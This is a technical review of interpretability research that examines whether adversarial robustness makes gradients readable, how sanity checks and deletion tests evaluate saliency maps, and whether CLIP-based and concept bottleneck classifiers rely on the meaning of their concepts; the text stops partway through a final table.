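If readable gradients and robustness share a cause, training for one might produce the other. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks with an objective that rewarded a small angle between the correct class's logit gradient and a target map, and penalised the gradient's size. The best targets were gradients from an adversarially trained network, smoothed by averaging over 50 noisy copies of each image.

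The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.7% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.4% | 32.3% |
| Matching scrambled maps | 85.7% | 29.2% |
| Matching an ordinary network's smoothed maps | 84.4% | 28.0% |
| Matching a robust network's smoothed maps | 85.7% | 46.6% |
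| Adversarial training | 90.3% | 59.4% |

The scrambled maps are the robust network's maps with their pixels in random order, so a person can't recognize anything in them. Training on the scrambled maps still produced about 60% of the improvement that the intact maps gave over ordinary training, presumably because the objective also keeps gradients small. The intact maps added another 17 percentage points, so their content matters too.

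Noack and colleagues conclude that readable gradients are a crucial factor in robustness. But the maps that improved robustness came from a network that was already robust, and the new network may have learned from them which features to use, whether or not a person could read them. The researchers reply that smoothing the maps helped further, especially when the attack differed from the one used to train the robust network. They treat smoothed maps as more readable, but they did not ask people to rate them. Using maps drawn by people would separate the effect of readability from the robust network's influence.

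### Changing the gradients without changing a prediction

A readable gradient can also be unrelated to how a network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this with the softmax formula, which turns the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) ÷ sum over all classes j of exp(fⱼ)

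If you add the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit, the numerator and each term of the sum are multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels. For example, logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give "cat" a probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 7 and 5. Every prediction stays the same, but the gradient of each logit changes:

new gradient of fᵢ = old gradient of fᵢ + gradient of g

Let g(x) be 1,000 times the total brightness of the pixels inside a teapot-shaped region. Its gradient is 1,000 inside the region and 0 outside, so it looks like a teapot when displayed as an image. If the multiplier is large enough, adding g to every logit would make the logit gradient for every class and every photograph look like a teapot, without changing how the network classifies any photograph.

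*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the problem on VGG19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. After a change to the network that left its outputs the same, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

The argument does not apply directly to loss gradients. For an image of class i,

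gradient of loss = −gradient of fᵢ + sum over j of (pⱼ × gradient of fⱼ)

The added function does not change the loss gradient. It contributes minus its own gradient through the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, plus the same gradient through the second. Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients, and Kim, Seo and Jeon scored them, so a softmax shift cannot explain either result. Noack and colleagues matched logit gradients, which a network could in principle adjust through a shift alone. But their networks became more robust, so they must have changed in other ways too.

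Srinivas and Fleuret give a different construction for loss gradients, in which they add a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε × sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this term changes the loss by at most 0.001, but its slope can reach 10. Two networks can therefore have almost the same loss everywhere but very different loss gradients.

This suggests that ordinary gradients may look noisy partly because training barely constrains them. Srinivas draws that conclusion in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* and recommends training networks to be robust, which makes them smoother and their gradients less arbitrary. If so, some of the improvement in the pictures could come from removing meaningless fluctuations, with little change in the evidence the network uses to choose a class.

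### Gradients as descriptions of typical images

Srinivas and Fleuret also proposed an explanation for readable logit gradients. One can treat exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the probability density of image x among images of class i. The logit gradient then points towards images more typical of the class under this implicit density. For the class "cat", the gradient may show what cats look like without showing how the network distinguishes them from dogs.

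To test the idea, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs from 100 classes, and pushed the implicit density either towards that of real images or away from it. They generated images by starting from random inputs and following each network's logit gradients, and tested whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
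| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density pushed towards real images | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density pushed away from real images | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The networks' accuracy on photographs differed by less than 6 percentage points, but the recognisability of their generated images differed by more than 60. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network's gradients are recognisable.

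In another experiment, which bears on the scores that Kim, Seo and Jeon reported, the same researchers replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average value and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the result. Gradients from the network with the gradient penalty identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did.

A gradient map from one network can therefore score well as an explanation of another. The map may only mark where the object is, which would make it informative about photographs in general. Alternatively, both networks may depend on the object, and the borrowed gradient may show that shared dependence with less noise. Testing a map that marks the object without using any network would help to decide between these explanations.

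### Why robust training favours natural-looking directions

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more general account covering adversarial training, gradient penalties and training with noise. "Perceptually aligned" means that the gradients resemble what people see. The account starts from the fact that almost all combinations of pixel values look like static. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Some small changes to a photograph, such as slightly widening a cat's ear, keep it on this surface, so it still looks natural. Others, such as adding random speckles, move it off the surface.

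A network is off-manifold robust if its output reacts much less to the part of a random change that leaves the surface than to the change as a whole. For very small changes, the output moves by the gradient times the change. If the noise has the same strength in all directions, the average squared reaction is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which gives

off-manifold share = (length of the gradient's off-surface part)² ÷ (length of the whole gradient)²

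If a gradient has a length of 3 along the surface and 4 away from it, the share of its squared length that points away is 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64. Reducing the second length to 1 lowers the share to 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1. The gradient now points mostly towards other natural-looking images, so a picture of it should also look more natural. Off-manifold robustness is therefore the same property as having gradients that lie along the surface, at least for very small changes.

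The robust training objective has no term for the surface, and a penalty on gradient size applies equally in all directions. But a network must respond to some changes along the surface, because those turn a cat into a dog. It can stop responding to changes off the surface while classifying almost as well, so training removes those responses first. Srinivas and colleagues support this argument with experiments but do not prove it for deep networks.

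The experiments used 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, estimated the surface near which real images lie. Perceptual alignment was scored with an automatic measure of visual similarity, which compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more typical. As robust training grew stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it hardly changed, and their gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's directions. When the training was too strong, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and both accuracy and the gradients' similarity to those directions declined, so more robustness does not always produce more readable gradients.

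This account is also hard to reconcile with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that non-robust features predict the class in ordinary photographs. If those features are part of natural images, they belong on the surface, and a network that stops using them should lose accuracy. An autoencoder that compresses images may discard such faint patterns, in which case they would appear to be off the surface in the experiment.

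Natural-looking gradients can also highlight non-semantic information. Srinivas and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier's gradients highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. A hospital watermark that predicts disease carries such information, so the ideal classifier's gradients would highlight it. This could help a person notice the watermark, but the watermark still would not be sound medical evidence.

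### Predicting what a unit responds to

Unlike these automatic measures, the experiment in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people could predict anything about a network. It compared nine image networks, including an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, by asking people about individual units, the components whose activity makes up a layer's output.

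For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would score 50%. The example images were either natural photographs or synthetic images, which an algorithm creates by following the unit's gradient until its activity is high or low. The researchers tested 84 randomly chosen units in most networks, and about 30 people judged each unit.

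With synthetic examples, people predicted the adversarially trained network's units significantly better than the ordinary ResNet-50's. They also did better on it than on every other network except GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier. This is direct evidence that more readable gradient-based pictures can help people predict something about a network.

But natural photographs were far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained network. With natural examples, people scored around 80% for all the networks. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that none were practically relevant. Adversarial training made the synthetic images more helpful, but it gave little or no benefit to people who had natural examples.

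The task was also as easy as possible, because the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs for the ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP version, scores with natural examples dropped sharply and scores with synthetic ones fell close to chance. They did not repeat this with the adversarially trained network, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold on the harder task. Predicting one unit's activity is also very different from predicting what label the whole network will choose.

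### Do robust networks classify as people do?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training makes networks categorize images as people do. If it did, a person could predict a network's label by looking at the image. The researchers took four strong, adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one choosing "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

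Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to expose its disagreements. The majority vote of the other participants matched a participant's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched them only about half the time.

The figure of about 50% partly reflects the design, because whenever a person chose one of the two labels, exactly one of the two classifiers agreed. The average over the four therefore had to be close to 50%, though an individual classifier could have scored much higher. In a simulation, Reznik and colleagues found that a classifier whose probabilities matched people's choices would have scored about 86%. So none of the four classifies these pictures as people do, but the 50% doesn't measure how far each one is from human judgement.

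A fairer estimate comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these classifiers, robustness to attack did not correlate significantly with agreement with people. But all 17 were highly robust, so the comparison may have missed a difference between robust and ordinary networks.

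The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network's judgements closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in which researchers made pictures that ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified differently. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training may therefore move a network's judgements towards people's but still leave a large gap.

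Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared the accuracy under attack of 118 image networks of many kinds with their average scores on three groups of benchmarks, 106 in total. Similarity to recordings from primates' brains explained up to 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only for the weakest attack. Performance on engineered vision tasks, such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27%.

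Some individual benchmarks, including shape bias on cue-conflict images, had much stronger correlations. The shape-bias correlation is weak support for human-like vision, because in the experiment by Kim, Lee and colleagues, adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias without making it better at recognising shapes. The comparison by Hoak and colleagues is also correlational, and its networks differed in design and training data, so it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

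### Which claim survives

There is good evidence that adversarial training makes gradients look better, provided the training is not excessive. Different groups have seen the effect on several datasets, and automatic comparisons with image generators match the visual impression.

There is also good evidence that adversarial training reduces the use of imperceptible patterns, but it comes from attacks and relabelling experiments rather than the gradient pictures. The reduction is incomplete. The four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested scored 71% to 80% on ordinary photographs, but only 42% to 62% when an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps. The training also does not discourage the use of non-semantic information that is large enough to see, such as a watermark.

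The claim that people understand adversarially trained networks better has little support. The clearest gain is in predicting individual units from synthetic images, and natural photographs work better for that task. A more direct test would be to plant watermarks in some training sets, train ordinary and adversarially trained networks on them, and ask people to use the gradients to identify which networks depend on a watermark. The result would support the claim if people found more of the watermarks with the adversarially trained networks' gradients, without raising more false alarms.

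## Saliency maps and networks with random weights

The input gradient is the simplest saliency map, and researchers have developed dozens of other methods, many meant to give clearer pictures. A map that marks the bird in a photograph looks right whether or not the network depends on those pixels. Several groups have therefore tested whether saliency maps change with what a network has learned, and whether they mark the content it uses.

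### Why a convincing picture is weak evidence

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared common saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, but its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Because objects have edges, a viewer can easily mistake such an image for an explanation of the classification.

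Different methods also disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations was below 0.5. (Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.) They argue that every method builds in assumptions, such as what counts as a blank input, so two maps may measure different things, though this is rarely visible from the maps themselves.

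### Random weights and shuffled labels

To find out whether a map depends on what the network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues destroyed the learning in stages:

1. They computed a saliency map for a trained network.
2. They replaced the output layer's weights with random values and computed the map again.
3. They continued downwards through the network until every weight was random. For Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps.
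4. At each step, they measured how similar the new map was to the original.

They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact, with similar results. The table describes six methods and what happened to their maps.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | With random weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Rate at which the class's logit changes with the pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Responses of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their effect on the logit, which gives a coarse map | Map changes |
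| Gradient × input | Gradient times the pixel's value | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the real one, times the difference between the two | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, computed by discarding negative values on the way back through the network | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM times guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |

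If a saliency map stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, it can't show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues therefore concluded that guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM fail the test, while gradients and GradCAM pass.

Gradient × input and integrated gradients keep the outline because they multiply by the image. A black pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is pure noise. The gradient alone can also show edges when the weights are random. In a network with a single layer of 3×3 filters, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine neighbouring units are active. In a patch of uniform colour, every pixel has the same pattern of active neighbours and so the same gradient. The pattern changes only at edges, so they stand out.

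In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels to remove any real relation between image and label. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but these networks did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and gradient × input and integrated gradients maps again showed the digit's outline.

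A map that stays the same in this test doesn't explain how the network relates an image to its correct label. It may still describe the network accurately, because a network that memorises handwritten digits can use little except their strokes to tell them apart.

### Disputes about the verdict

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop version of the experiments, objected to how the comparison treated integrated gradients. That version took absolute values, which erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. It also counted black pixels, which score 0 in every map. If a share z of the pixels scores 0 in both maps and the other scores are unrelated positive numbers, then for large maps

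Spearman correlation = 3z ÷ (3z + (1 − z)²)

Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black, which gives a correlation of about 0.98 between maps that have nothing else in common. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomized the output layer. Multiplying one image by two sets of random numbers gives two maps with a correlation of 0.42, so 0.4 is about what unrelated weights would give. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to 0. Integrated gradients therefore depend on the weights, but a person looking at an unsigned picture might not notice. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports both signed and unsigned results.

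Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise another of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index. For two maps A and B, one of its factors is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which the test treats as an excellent result. A method that drew random dots would thus get a nearly perfect score. Ordinary gradients look much like static, so their good scores may be partly due to noise. The measure also contradicted the overall verdict on GradCAM. On ImageNet, it put GradCAM's maps among the least changed, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

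Binder and colleagues also object to starting from the output layer. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, and random weights give it a positive total effect, the chance that the other group has a larger effect is at most about 3%. Some networks, including ResNets, have skip connections that copy information past a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output. In these cases, an accurate map should change only a little, and adding noise to it would improve its score.

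The choice of task also affects whether the maps differ. In a picture of a single digit, a random network's map may mark the digit, which is also what the trained network's map should mark. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for a network trained on this task and both photographs for a random network. The evidence is a set of example pictures, but it shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training.

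Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test by randomising all the weights and measuring the change in each map's entropy, a measure of how widely its scores are spread:

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) ÷ entropy with trained weights

Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients. But maps made of random scores sometimes ranked above GradCAM by small margins, so the repaired test doesn't rank methods reliably either. All the methods' maps changed to some degree when the weights were randomised, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the test is treated as yes-or-no.

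The critics accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, and Yona and Greenfeld suggest that, when used this way, it may be too weak to distinguish between the methods. A map must pass the test to be useful, but passing is far from sufficient, since noise computed from the weights would also pass. Some recent work adds controls. For example, *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth system, randomises all the weights with five different seeds. It also compares the maps with the input, which would expose a map that merely copies it.

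### Text classifiers with an untrained top

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, applied the idea to methods that score words. They used four pretrained language networks and four datasets, including film reviews and short biographies. Each classifier was a pretrained network with a few new layers on top, and the "untrained" version had random weights only in those new layers.

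Their main score, infidelity, is the share of words one must remove, most important first, before the predicted label changes. Lower is better. The table gives the averages for BERT, one of the four networks, on sentences from film reviews. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP estimates each word's contribution by removing many combinations of words.

| Order of removal | Trained | Untrained |
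| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 61% | 49% |
| Gradient | 50% | 42% |
| SmoothGrad | 46% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 38% | 43% |
| SHAP | 22% | 26% |

An untrained classifier still computes its label from the words, so a good method should find the words that change it. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless count it as a failure that every method beats random order on the untrained classifier. The result is better read as evidence that low infidelity does not show that an explanation reflects what the classifier learned. It also takes fewer words to change the untrained classifier's label, even in random order, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Relative to random order, SHAP needed 64% fewer words for the trained classifier and 47% fewer for the untrained one. For integrated gradients, the figures were 38% and 12%.

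Comparing the top-ranked words gives more troubling results for the gradient methods. Zafar and colleagues trained each classifier twice from different random starting weights, and the two versions gave the same label for 88% to 98% of the texts. They took the most important quarter of the words from each version and divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. Two random selections would score about 14%.

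| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

By this measure, a trained classifier's gradient explanation was as close to an untrained classifier's as to that of a nearly equivalent trained one. Some of the overlap must come from the pretrained network that all the versions share. Losing the signs may also contribute, as it did for images. The gradient methods here used the length of each word's gradient, which is never negative, while SHAP's scores can be positive or negative.

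### Images with a known answer

Randomizing a network's weights tests whether a saliency map depends on the network, but not whether the map marks the right pixels. Testing that requires knowing what the network uses. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM dataset by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 100,000 images, 1,000 for each pairing of ten objects with ten scenes. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then checked what each depended on.

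| Network | Full image | Object removed | Scene removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained on scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

The object network has a reliance of 0.89 on the object, while the scene network's is slightly negative. A good saliency map should therefore give the object's pixels more importance in the object network:

contrast = average importance of object pixels in the object network − the same average in the scene network

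GradCAM had the highest contrast of the saliency methods, while guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks. This supports the original conclusion about guided backpropagation. The objections to half-random networks don't apply here because both networks were fully trained.

In a finer-grained version, Yang and Kim trained scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in every picture of some scenes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM's scores for the dog followed these losses more closely than the other saliency maps' scores did, most of which changed much less.

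Yang and Kim also added a dog to each scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's output was almost the same as without it. Most methods, with the exception of GradCAM and the plain gradient, still changed the importance they gave that region by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. A map that gave every pixel the same importance would score perfectly on this measure but have zero contrast, so the measures need to be used together.

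In BAM, the experimenters knew where to look, but a person checking a real classifier may not suspect that the images contain a hospital watermark. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), tested this situation by planting signals in training images and confirming that the classifiers depended on them. The explanations were poor at revealing a signal the user did not already suspect, especially one like a blurred background. A map can mark the background without showing that the blur matters. Saliency maps also sometimes highlighted a planted signal that the classifier did not use, so a user who looked for a watermark could wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on it.

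### Deleting what the map marks

For most networks, researchers don't know in advance which pixels matter, so they often test a saliency map by deletion. They replace pixels with filler, from most to least important according to the map, and track the score for the predicted class. If the score falls quickly, the map does well on the test. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler and restores the most important pixels first.

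Deletion tests can lead to the opposite conclusion from the random-weight test. When Binder and colleagues replaced the regions ranked most important with blurred copies, guided backpropagation identified influential regions substantially better than plain gradients or integrated gradients.

However, a photograph with thousands of blank pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, and this difference alone may lower the score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which avoids this problem by training a new network on the altered images. Kim, Seo and Jeon used the same approach to score the gradients of robust networks.

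But the new network can learn from evidence that the original didn't use, which can make ROAR misleading. If a map for the hypothetical watermark classifier correctly marks only the watermark, a network retrained without the watermark can use the visible signs of disease, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. If another map also marks the signs of disease, which the original classifier doesn't use when a watermark is present, accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR would therefore rank the second map higher, even though it describes the original classifier less accurately.

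### The fill-in value can choose the winner

Without retraining, the result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Suppose a classifier's output is 3a + b, and an image has pixel values a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.3 for a and 0.9 for b, so b matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 raises the output by an average of 1.5 for a and 0.5 for b, so a matters more. Gradient × input ranks b first, which matches the result of setting pixels to zero, and the plain gradient ranks a first, which matches the result of adding noise.

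*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) proves a similar result for the deletion score of any linear model. When deleted pixels are replaced with zeros, the best methods include gradient × input and integrated gradients. When they are replaced with uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Neither choice is wrong, because the two scores measure the effects of different changes to the image.

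The problem also affects deep networks. Picard and colleagues compared over 15 methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50, and found that the deletion ranking varied strongly with the filler. A researcher could therefore choose a filler that favours a particular method. The insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 fillers, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, judging by the network's internal responses. The ranking's stability may therefore mostly reflect how the network handles such images. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data.

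A good filler should remove information without making the image too unfamiliar, and the standard fillers that did better at one did worse at the other. The network often predicted a class confidently even when the image was made entirely of filler. Filling the gaps with an image generator can restore the evidence that the test should remove. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace the snow with more snow.

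Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that brings the response of the network's last internal layer as close to zero as possible, and use its pixels as the filler. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fillers, but showing that the resulting ranking of methods is correct would require a comparison on networks whose important pixels are known, such as those trained on BAM.

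## Classifiers built on named concepts, tested with random words

Researchers add saliency maps to a classifier after training it, but some classifiers have the explanation built in. These classifiers score each image against written descriptions or named concepts and compute the label from those scores, so the scores look like reasons for the label. To test whether the words matter, researchers replace them with random ones and see whether accuracy falls.

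### Classifying an image by comparing it with text

Most of these classifiers use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length (512 in one common version). The similarity between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To classify a photograph, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the photograph.

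Menon and Vondrick extended this method by having the language model GPT-3 list visual features for each class, such as "a round shape" for a waffle. They attached each feature to the class name and averaged:

class score = average, over the class's descriptions, of similarity(image, class name + description)

The individual similarities seem to show which features CLIP found in the photograph.

A concept bottleneck model scores an image for each concept on a fixed list, such as "curved beak", and usually leaves out the class name. A final layer, usually linear, multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds them up for each class. Supporters consider this interpretable because a person can see which concepts contributed to a decision, and can correct a wrong score to see whether the label changes. Early models learned their concept scores from images that people had labelled with concepts.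 Many newer ones avoid this labelling by using CLIP's similarity between the image and the concept's name as the score.

### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, noticed that many of GPT-3's descriptions could not help classify images. One listed "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which is a dish, and others mentioned smells. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class names but replaces the descriptions with random words ("foot loud") and random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), using the same ones for every class. The table shows average accuracy on eight image collections for one version of CLIP.

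| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.3% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.6% |
| GPT-3 descriptions picked at random, the same for every class | 58.2% |
| Random words and characters | 58.6% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.0% |

In two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions did slightly better than the random text, by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

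Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, which reduces the effect of any single wording. If CLIP benefited from the meaning of the descriptions, using only the best-matching description for each class should also help. But on a larger group of eleven collections, this lowered accuracy from 55.0% with class names alone to 54.7%, while averaging raised it to 56.1%.

The descriptions still had some influence, since descriptions of the wrong class made results worse. Real descriptions also changed more of CLIP's answers than random text did, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, even on collections where random text scored higher. The two kinds of text therefore affected CLIP's answers differently, even though their average scores were equal.

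Adding a broad category to the prompts helped more than adding detailed descriptions. For satellite images, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. But when Roth and colleagues swapped the categories between collections, "land use" gave slightly higher accuracy on bird photographs (52.6%) than "bird" did (52.2%), so a word can raise accuracy for reasons other than its meaning.

### Taking the class name out of the descriptions

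Every WaffleCLIP prompt repeats the class name, which makes it hard to tell what the rest of the text contributes. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, therefore used the class name in only one text per class. Apart from a constant factor, their score is

class score = w × similarity(image, class name) + average similarity(image, description without the name)

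Setting w to 0 leaves only the descriptions. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Descriptions | ImageNet | Birds | Satellite images | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned to classes at random | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| Written by a language model for the class | 11.7% | 3.5% | 28.1% | 3.2% |
| Selected by Ma and colleagues | 50.2% | 41.5% | 43.2% | 51.5% |

The randomly assigned descriptions did about as well as guessing, which supports the view that random text had helped only by varying the prompt around the class name. The language model's own descriptions contained some usable meaning, but very little for birds and flowers.

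The last row is weaker evidence for well-chosen descriptions than it looks, because the descriptions only had to separate three classes. For each image, Ma and colleagues first used the class names to find CLIP's three best guesses, then selected descriptions that fitted labelled training photographs of one candidate better than those of the other two. CLIP's first guess is right for 61.9% of ImageNet photographs, so picking one of the three candidates at random would score at least a third of that, or 21%. The descriptions in the first row scored 0.1%, so they must have competed across all 1,000 classes. Ma and colleagues found no real gain from limiting the language model's descriptions to the same three candidates, but the class name also counted in that comparison.

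Selecting descriptions can make even arbitrary text useful. When Ma and colleagues applied their selection procedure to a random pool of descriptions and also used the class name, accuracy on flowers was 66.1%, compared with 66.4% for GPT-3's descriptions and 62.8% for the class name alone. On satellite images, the random pool did not improve accuracy, while GPT-3's descriptions added 9 points. A method that uses labelled images to choose its text can therefore exploit any class information in the similarities between images and text. Concept bottleneck models have more freedom to do this because they learn a weight for every concept and class.

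### Why random concepts can work

Suppose an embedding x has d numbers and each concept corresponds to a direction in the same space. If the K concept directions form the rows of a matrix P, the concept scores are

s = Px

An ordinary linear classifier would compute its class scores directly from the embedding as Wx. If K is at least d and the directions span the whole space, as random directions almost always do, P has full column rank. It then has a pseudoinverse P⁺, a matrix for which P⁺P leaves every x unchanged. A final layer with weights WP⁺ gives

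(WP⁺)s = WP⁺Px = Wx

The concept model can thus make exactly the same predictions as the ordinary classifier, whatever its concepts are called.

For example, suppose a photograph has the embedding (2, 1), the concept "pizza" points along (1, 1), and "invoice" points along (1, −1). The photograph scores 2 + 1 = 3 for pizza and 2 − 1 = 1 for invoice. If the ordinary classifier's score for "cat" is the embedding's first number plus three times its second, the photograph gets 5. The concept model gets the same score by doubling the pizza score and subtracting the invoice score, and these weights match the ordinary classifier for every embedding. Its explanation would be that the photograph shows a cat because it resembles pizza and does not resemble an invoice.

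Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem, because two linear steps in a row amount to one. They report over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes, for concept models whose concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. To address the problem, they add a nonlinear layer to the part that computes the concept scores. The two steps then no longer reduce to one, but the scores for meaningless words still depend on the image, so they may still carry class information that a final layer can use. Tapli and colleagues also recommend comparing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones as standard practice. This comparison is needed with or without the extra layer.

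With fewer concepts than embedding dimensions, the final layer can't reproduce every possible classifier, but it may still classify accurately. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used random dictionary phrases as concepts for CIFAR-10, with 512-dimensional embeddings, and reached 90% accuracy with 64 phrases. Separating ten classes probably takes far fewer than 512 directions, and 64 random ones evidently capture most of the information needed to tell them apart.

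In a second experiment, they compared random phrases with LaBo, a concept model whose concepts come from a language model.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of concepts | 60 | 200 | 400 |
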